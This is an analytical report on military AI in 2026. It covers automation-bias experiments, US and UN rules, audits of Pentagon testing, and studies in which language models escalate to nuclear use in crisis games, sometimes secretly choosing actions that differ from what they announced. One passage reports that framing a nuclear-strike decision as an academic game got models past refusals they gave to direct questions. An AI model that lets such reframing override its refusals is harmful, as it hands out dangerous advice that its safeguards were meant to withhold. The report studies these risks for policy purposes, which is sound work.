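- The advice was either right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, after advice from an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time, people with a moderate amount 25%, and people with the most 16%. They attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who trust AI when they know a little about it, while people who know more have learned where it fails.

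The differences are modest, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right later changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got every one wrong and then received advice from an algorithm. Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both hid more of the aircraft and imposed time pressure, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

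The experiment's main weakness is that changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants got about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, and someone that close to guessing should listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

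In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

When the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 such errors, and the true rate could plausibly be about 4% to 12%. The gap between the groups is still unlikely to be due to chance.

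Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was a person or an algorithm. The public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets' response is sensible, but if a supplier or a department exaggerates how well it has tested a system, officers trained this way could trust it too much.

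Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice in 44% and 45% of rounds, respectively. These figures are probably far too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and an algorithm advised them in about 44% of rounds, so they had advice in about 520 easier rounds. The analysis covered 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm already agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

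The results may not apply to targeting, because participants made up their minds before they saw the advice. An officer using Maven sees the software's ranked list first and may never form an independent view. The algorithm in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a system that armed forces adopt should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. People can therefore review a better system less carefully and be more likely to miss its rare errors.

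The experiment also tested only one type of mistake, acting on wrong advice. Another type is failing to act because a machine gave no warning, as in the reported overreliance on Maven before the Minab strike. A cadet who is good at spotting a misidentified aircraft might still assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning.

### How much time each target gets

The number of reviewers determines how long each one can spend on a recommendation. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, the number of targets the US military says it struck on the first day in Iran, and a person must review each one within that day.

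The real staffing isn't public, so I assume 20 reviewers split evenly between two 12-hour shifts, with ten on duty at any time. The figure of 20 comes from the Army's Maven targeting cell, although its members did much more than review. Ten people on duty around the clock provide 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review a day, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations.

| Change to the assumptions | Minutes per recommendation |
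|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Reviewers reject one in five, so the system has to produce 1,250 to get 1,000 targets | 11.5 |
| Two people have to review each recommendation | 7.2 |
| Half of the recommendations arrive in the first three hours | 3.6 during those hours |
| Only two reviewers are on duty | 2.9 |

Fourteen minutes is enough to compare a database entry with a recent satellite image, which could have revealed the error at Minab. It is probably not enough to get new intelligence from another agency. Three minutes might be enough to read the entry and look at one image. DoD's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not set a minimum review time.

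Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly, for example by spending 10 minutes on each of 900 routine recommendations and 54 minutes on each of the other 100. This requires someone to know which 100 need the extra time, and the Minab site, with its outdated database entry, would probably have looked routine.

The example probably understates the time available for many of the first day's targets, since officials had chosen them before the war. More time also doesn't help if the standard for approval is too low. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept. If so, officers might have approved many of the same targets after a longer review under the same rules.

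### Language models in simulated crises

Advice about a crisis is harder to check than the identity of an aircraft, because there may be no correct answer. Researchers have therefore studied what language models choose when they act as a government. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight fictional countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models could choose from 27 actions over a simulated 14 days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

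Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. These studies used older models, but the comparison with human experts is valuable because later studies often lack one.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

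At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

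GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference. But a buyer who tested the model only in crises without a deadline could have greatly overestimated its caution.

The game's rules partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore tended to lose ground. The instructions also told some players that their opportunity might not come again. But the rules can't fully explain the nuclear use, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When Payne had GPT-5.2 play itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

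In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models separate questions instead of running a continuous game. They varied the countries and wording in 151 scenarios and asked each resulting question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Less than 2% of each model's answers recommended nuclear use.

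That figure is a rate per decision, while Payne's 95% is the share of games with any nuclear use, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap between the two figures probably comes from Payne's rules and from players reacting to each other.

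The models' inconsistency may matter more to a military staff than their average aggressiveness. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once gets a confident recommendation and no sign that the next one might differ. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but agreement wouldn't prove the advice was good. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended nuclear use most often.

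On average, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because it could reflect real differences in strategy. The language of the question can also change the answer. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

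A model's behavior when it plays a president in a game is weak evidence of what happens when military staff use a model as an adviser. The model's choice takes effect immediately in the game, but in a headquarters it would be one suggestion among several. Officers could reject it, ask for more information or consult an ally. They would also have orders and classified intelligence that the model might not have seen.

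A fixed list of options can make a model seem blunter than it would be in conversation. When Jensen and colleagues let models propose an option that wasn't on the list, the models did so in 19% of the retested answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control proposals were for cooperation with conditions attached.

Framing a decision as a game can also bypass a model's safeguards. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The games are therefore less representative of ordinary use, and a user could get around a refusal by describing the task differently.

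A better experiment would give the same crisis to many military staffs, let a randomly chosen half use a model, and compare their decisions. Some of the model's advice should be deliberately bad, to test who notices. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together, and for experts' answers to the same scenarios the models are given. Without those answers, it is impossible to know whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of cases is more aggressive than the officers it would advise.

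### What cadets and the public think

West Point cadets were enthusiastic about AI but doubted that it is more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues measured opinion by subtracting the percentage who disagreed with a statement from the percentage who agreed. Cadets scored +88 on whether AI has many beneficial uses, compared with +73 for the young members of the public. They scored −7 on whether AI is more accurate than humans, compared with +27 for the public group. The cadets' doubts are consistent with their greater resistance to wrong advice. However, cadets have not yet commanded troops and may think differently from experienced officers.

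Several organisations polled Americans about the dispute between DoD and Anthropic in early 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult ran one survey for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) and another for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) published a third, and the polling firm Change Research published a fourth, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The table paraphrases the questions.

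| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Should companies be allowed to restrict how their AI is used, or have to give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| ARI, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Should the military have safeguards against using AI for mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons? | 66% yes, 18% no, 16% not sure |
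| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | The same voters | Should it be able to compel access to analyse citizens' personal data? | 66% no |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | Nearly half sided with Anthropic |

Support for company limits in ITIF's poll depended on how the question was worded. 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported limits even if the government wanted to use the technology differently. When the question set company limits against full military access for national security, support fell to 58% among Democrats and 43% among Republicans. Much of the support therefore seems to depend on whether people are thinking about what the military might lose.

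The wording of ARI's question makes agreement easy. It covers safeguards against AI "for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight", so someone who opposes the surveillance but would accept the weapons has no suitable answer, and "no human oversight" sounds bad to most people. ARI also had a position in the dispute, and disclosed that one of its vice presidents had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

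The Demand Progress result is more informative because the same voters answered questions about two purposes. Opposition to compelled access was 13 points higher for citizens' data than for military operations. People seem to object more when the government might use AI on them than on an enemy. This fits the theory that demands for scrutiny come from those who bear the burden. It also suggests that the public will press harder for oversight of surveillance than of targeting abroad.

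Opinion about Anthropic's punishment was more divided. ITIF found that 50% of people who had heard of the dispute called the penalty government overreach, while 35% called it necessary for national security. Republicans leaned the other way, with 39% calling it overreach and 44% necessary. Some of them may have been judging the administration more than its AI policy.

ITIF's poll took place three days before the United States began bombing Iran, and the other three took place during the second week of the war. The four polls can't show whether the war changed opinion, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment, telling a random half of the participants that the country is at war and then asking everyone the same question about AI companies. But the experiment would measure the effect of an imagined war, which could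 be much weaker than that of a real one with American casualties.

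## Written rules on military AI and how they have changed

Most American rules on military AI are orders and directives, which the president or the secretary of defense can rewrite without a vote in Congress. International law is harder to change, but very little of it mentions AI.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon adopted its first policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012. It required two approvals by senior officials for most such weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it and kept both approvals. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but an official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change", and Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

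The central rule in both versions is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. American diplomats have defended the flexible wording, arguing that no single level of control suits every weapon. For example, the captain of a ship under missile attack has no time to approve each shot, but might use judgment in deciding when to switch on an automatic defence.

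The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or to stop or request further instructions from an operator. Operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing and switch it off. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must confirm that realistic tests, training and a legal review have taken place, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its data or surroundings.

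Three officials conduct the senior review: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for either research or acquisition, depending on the stage. Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people on them from sudden or massed attacks, by firing at equipment such as missiles
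- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones in the same way, an exemption added in 2023
- weapons such as jammers that act on equipment without lethal or physical force

The first exemption depends on how precisely the operator has chosen the target. A drone sent to attack a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. An American version of Russia's upgraded Lancet, which can reportedly select targets from categories set before launch, would therefore need senior review.

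The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, so the senior review, which is the strictest internal check, is easiest to remove in a war. The waiver doesn't cover the legal review, which is required by a separate part of the directive. Since 2023, Congress has required DoD to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

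Decision-support systems fall largely outside the directive because it does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers software that ranks targets inside a missile, but usually not the same software on a screen in a headquarters. Even if DoD treated the headquarters software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not need senior review, because an officer still selects the target. DoD's general AI principles do apply to targeting software such as Maven. They call for traceable methods, defined uses and a way to switch a system off, but they don't require any particular official to approve it.

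### The prohibited uses of 2024

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the White House published a framework alongside it that listed prohibited uses. Under the framework, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
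- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

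Some of these prohibitions restated existing law or policy. The nuclear rule, for instance, repeated a commitment from the 2022 review of American nuclear policy. The rule on civilian casualties went further by covering decision-support software that the weapons directive does not. It still allowed a system to estimate casualties if the system was well tested and its supervisors were trained.

The memorandum remained in force until June 2026, so the casualty rule applied when the United States began bombing Iran. DoD has not published evidence showing whether the testing of Maven's tools for estimating civilian harm met the rule.

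### The changes of 2026

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum left the weapons directive and Biden's list in place. It changed the rules mainly by ordering "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, which removed suppliers' restrictions. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he set up a board that could waive requirements not imposed by statute. Without suppliers' limits, the only written limits are the law and the government's own policies, so an administration's changes to those policies matter more.

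The revised targeting doctrine followed in April. It says American forces "may require" completely autonomous systems because of speed and rivals' progress in AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but DoD's main directive does not require it.

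On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. It rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the list of prohibited uses.

| Subject | Position under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Biden's list of prohibited uses | Removed. The public text bars using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
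| Responsibility of commanders and agency heads | Kept |
| Testing of AI systems | Kept as a general duty, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Directive 3000.09 | Kept for now, with an update due within 90 days and a review every year |
| Suppliers' control over their products | New rule that no company may be able to disable or degrade a system the forces depend on |
| Companies that repeatedly act against the policy | New duty to end their contracts, with written exceptions of up to a year |

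The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since agencies already could not break the law. The public text also does not replace the earlier conditions on casualty estimates or the earlier rule about nuclear decisions. Removing them does not authorise an AI system to launch a nuclear weapon, and similar rules may exist in other policies or in the order's classified annex. But inspectors general and members of Congress no longer have a single public list to check agencies against.

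The rule on suppliers would prevent an American company from withdrawing services from a military customer, as Microsoft did with the Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. A practical reason for the rule is that troops could die if a company switched off a system during an operation, but it also takes away a supplier's strongest means of acting on misuse. The order tells agencies to buy from several companies, which would protect the forces if one withdrew, without requiring each company to give up the power to do so.

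Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the order's references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). How much the order loosens the rules depends heavily on documents the public may not see. The updated weapons directive was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether DoD has issued it. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI, but the order does not direct DoD to drop the human-judgment rule or the senior review.

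### The Senate's draft law

Five days after Trump signed the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on a defence bill that would put some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and says more about what a system must have:

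- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that returns control to a person
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The target records could have helped settle whether Maven contributed to the Minab strike. Recording a language model's "logic" would be difficult, because the reasons it gives for a choice may not be what produced it. Investigators could learn more from the input data, the model version, the output and any changes people made to the output.

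The committee would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would not cover the choice of nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to restrict in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the final decision personally while relying on a model's ranked list of targets. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

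The committee's draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its AI provisions mostly follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them.

No final version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill had emerged by mid-November. The House's bill includes a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The committee version also had a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Some form of incident reporting has the best chance of surviving, since both chambers have proposed it.

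The full Senate never debated its version. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, when Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action against Iran. Both bills expire if Congress does not agree on a compromise by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that date, so he could propose the same AI rules again.

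### Weapons reviews and European exemptions

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the most general international rule on new weapons. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. The US Department of Defense still conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

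States disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. It may, because a way of choosing targets could count as a method of warfare. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. If a model changes after delivery, the version lawyers approved may no longer be the one troops use.

Europe's two main sets of AI rules do not cover military use. The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has duties under the act if an army also buys the model, but the army's own use is exempt. The Council of Europe's AI convention, also from 2024, excludes all matters of national defence.

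Governments kept defence under national control through both exemptions, neither of which was a response to the war in Ukraine. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act already excluded military systems in April 2021, ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has excluded national defence from its work since it was founded in 1949.

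### The 2026 summit and the Geneva talks

A series of summits on responsible military AI has produced political declarations with no legal force. The United States and China both endorsed the first, at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its declaration, which covered human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. The United States declined to sign before the bombing of Iran began, so that campaign cannot explain its refusal.

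Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Government experts had agreed on possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They had not decided whether the agreement should be legally binding.

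Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement midway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Decisions need consensus among the treaty's 128 parties, so a single state can block an agreement. Diplomats cited in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a report by the Greek news site InfoCom, said Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled.

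Delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed on 21 November that experts will spend two years preparing an agreement and will recommend whether to make it binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

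Russia has long argued that existing law is enough without a new treaty. China's position is more ambiguous. It said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. The definition covered only weapons that kill without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, attack indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect, so a weapon with an off switch would not qualify. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning such "unacceptable" weapons and regulating the rest. It has been clearer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them.

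Supporters could write a treaty outside this forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but the largest producers might not join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both earlier treaties. Treaty rules can also weaken when members feel threatened. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they see Russia as a threat.

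### Arguments for looser and stricter rules

Supporters of looser rules argue that people are too slow for some kinds of fighting. This is clearly true of defence against a mass missile attack, but the American directive already exempts such defences from senior review. The case for looser rules is stronger for software that changes often. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require both approvals again, and Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their release. If a drone depended on such a model, officials would have to review it far more quickly, keep using an older version or loosen the rule.

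They also argue that American restrictions do not bind rivals. In his June order Trump accused competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". That is a good reason not to ban a useful weapon unilaterally, but a weaker reason to cut testing, because a drone that fails under jamming or attacks the wrong vehicle gives its owner no advantage. Looser rules could also make dangerous weapons easier for others to get. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people.

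The argument that existing law is enough is partly right, because commanders must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever technology they use. These duties don't specify how often to test a model, how recent the intelligence behind a target must be or which records to keep. The duty to take precautions applied at Minab, yet nobody compared the old database entry with a recent image. A rule requiring that comparison would have been easier to follow and to check than the general duty, provided DoD kept enough staff to do it.

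### War, rivalry or a change of government

| Change | Most likely reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 revision of the weapons directive | Routine update | Officials said the ten-year-old text was due for adjustments |
| 2024 memorandum and prohibited uses | Better models and rivalry | It came during rapid progress in AI and promoted faster adoption as well as limits |
| January 2026 memorandum | Change of government, with rivalry as a justification | It preceded the Iran campaign by about seven weeks |
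| April 2026 targeting doctrine | Rivalry and expected technology | The text cites adversaries, and the Joint Staff says the revision took several years |
| June 2026 order | Change of government and the dispute with Anthropic | It replaces a predecessor's policy and limits suppliers' control |
| Senate draft law | Concern about the new policies and the war, mainly among Democrats | Democrats wrote most of it after the Minab strike |
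| November 2026 Geneva mandate | Long-standing opposition to binding rules | The United States also opposed a binding treaty under Biden |

War is hardest to rule out as a cause of the June order and the Senate draft, since both came after the bombing of Iran began. The order mostly continues what Hegseth had started in January, so Trump would probably have issued something similar without the war. The Senate draft's ban on AI nuclear launches also predates the war, as members of both parties had proposed it in 2023. But the war gave legislators new reasons to act. Field links this year's attempts to check the Pentagon to lawmakers' concerns about Iran and to the dismissal of senior officers.

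In the United States, the executive branch loosened its rules mainly for reasons that predated the war. The war probably strengthened support in Congress for stricter rules, but anger about Iran also led Democrats to block debate on the bill that contained them.

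## What audits, test offices and legislatures have found

The Pentagon has had guidelines for responsible AI since 2021, and GAO reported in October 2026 on how closely Pentagon projects follow them. Their six tenets cover subjects such as governance, testing, requirements and staff training. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in an NPR report carried by KJZZ that the guidelines come from a memo and not a formal instruction. A project team can therefore fall short of them without breaking a binding rule.

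### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most teams had at least begun to apply the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

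The answer about operational risks is ambiguous. A team that has found a risk has at least looked for one and may be able to reduce it before delivery. The other four teams may have safer systems, or they may not have looked yet. The answer about requirements is more worrying. If the requirements for a targeting tool omit monitoring, a supplier can meet them all without providing it.

The answers show that these problems exist in some projects that matter to troops, but not how common they are across the department's more than 300 AI projects. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%, or roughly 20 to 200 projects. GAO instead selected the projects, apparently one from each component, so a service with 80 projects would count no more than an office with three. The officials were also describing their own work, and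 some projects were at an early stage, when a team might not yet have a monitoring plan.

GAO's evidence about the staff meant to help these teams is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. DoD authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in DoD's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The council where different parts of DoD discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into difficulties that more cooperation could have eased.

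GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. DoD agreed to both, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being restructured. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Feinberg had moved that office, which used to report directly to him, under the research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes his explanation that the move would help drive AI adoption. DoD had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them.

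Older recommendations are a better test of whether the department acts on audits. GAO had already told DoD to make someone responsible for defining its AI workforce and to spell out which organisations handle which parts of AI collaboration. Both recommendations remain open, and GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to carry them out. In a November 2024 evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General similarly found that two documents meant to define the AI office's role were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after the office began work.

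### The operational test office since May 2025

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over inadequate weapons testing. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. Wartime experience partly led to the office, although it came ten years after American troops left Vietnam.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. An August 2026 letter to him from members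 of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the budget cut at almost 80%.

The office later regained some posts. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), except for the row of other units, which is the total of 126 minus the units GAO lists.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
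| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other units | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **126** | **30** | **45** |

The test office's cyber team is almost back to its former size, but its land warfare team has 5 of its former 19 posts. The land warfare team would presumably oversee tests of the autonomous combat vehicles the Army wants by fiscal 2028. In the same reorganisation, the office lost a directorate that handled emerging technologies, Military Times reported in July 2026.

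The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so not all of the drop is a loss of oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each authorised post in January 2026, compared with 2.1 before posts were cut. Staff told GAO they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare.

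Staff also lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months, because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor that managed it. They had less access to secure rooms too, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. Deputy directors used to have a civilian rank roughly equivalent to that of a two-star general. Their replacements rank lower, which could make it harder for them to challenge the officers who run weapons programmes.

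GAO has not identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, though a smaller test office would be less likely to find one. GAO's warning about undocumented faults rests partly on statements from the remaining staff, who had an interest in defending their office. A fair check would compare the faults troops report in systems the office tested with those in similar systems it did not test, but that could take years.

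Hegseth defended greater speed when he announced wider changes to weapons buying in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops can die waiting for equipment that already works well enough, but commanders can only weigh the two risks if someone has measured how well the new equipment works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former defence officials made a similar objection when he announced the cut to the test office.

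The test office initially lost 76% of its civilian posts. DoD as a whole eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, or 10% of the total, according to Army Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026). The general reduction in staff therefore does not explain the test office's cut.

### Civilian-harm staff, lawyers and the inspector general

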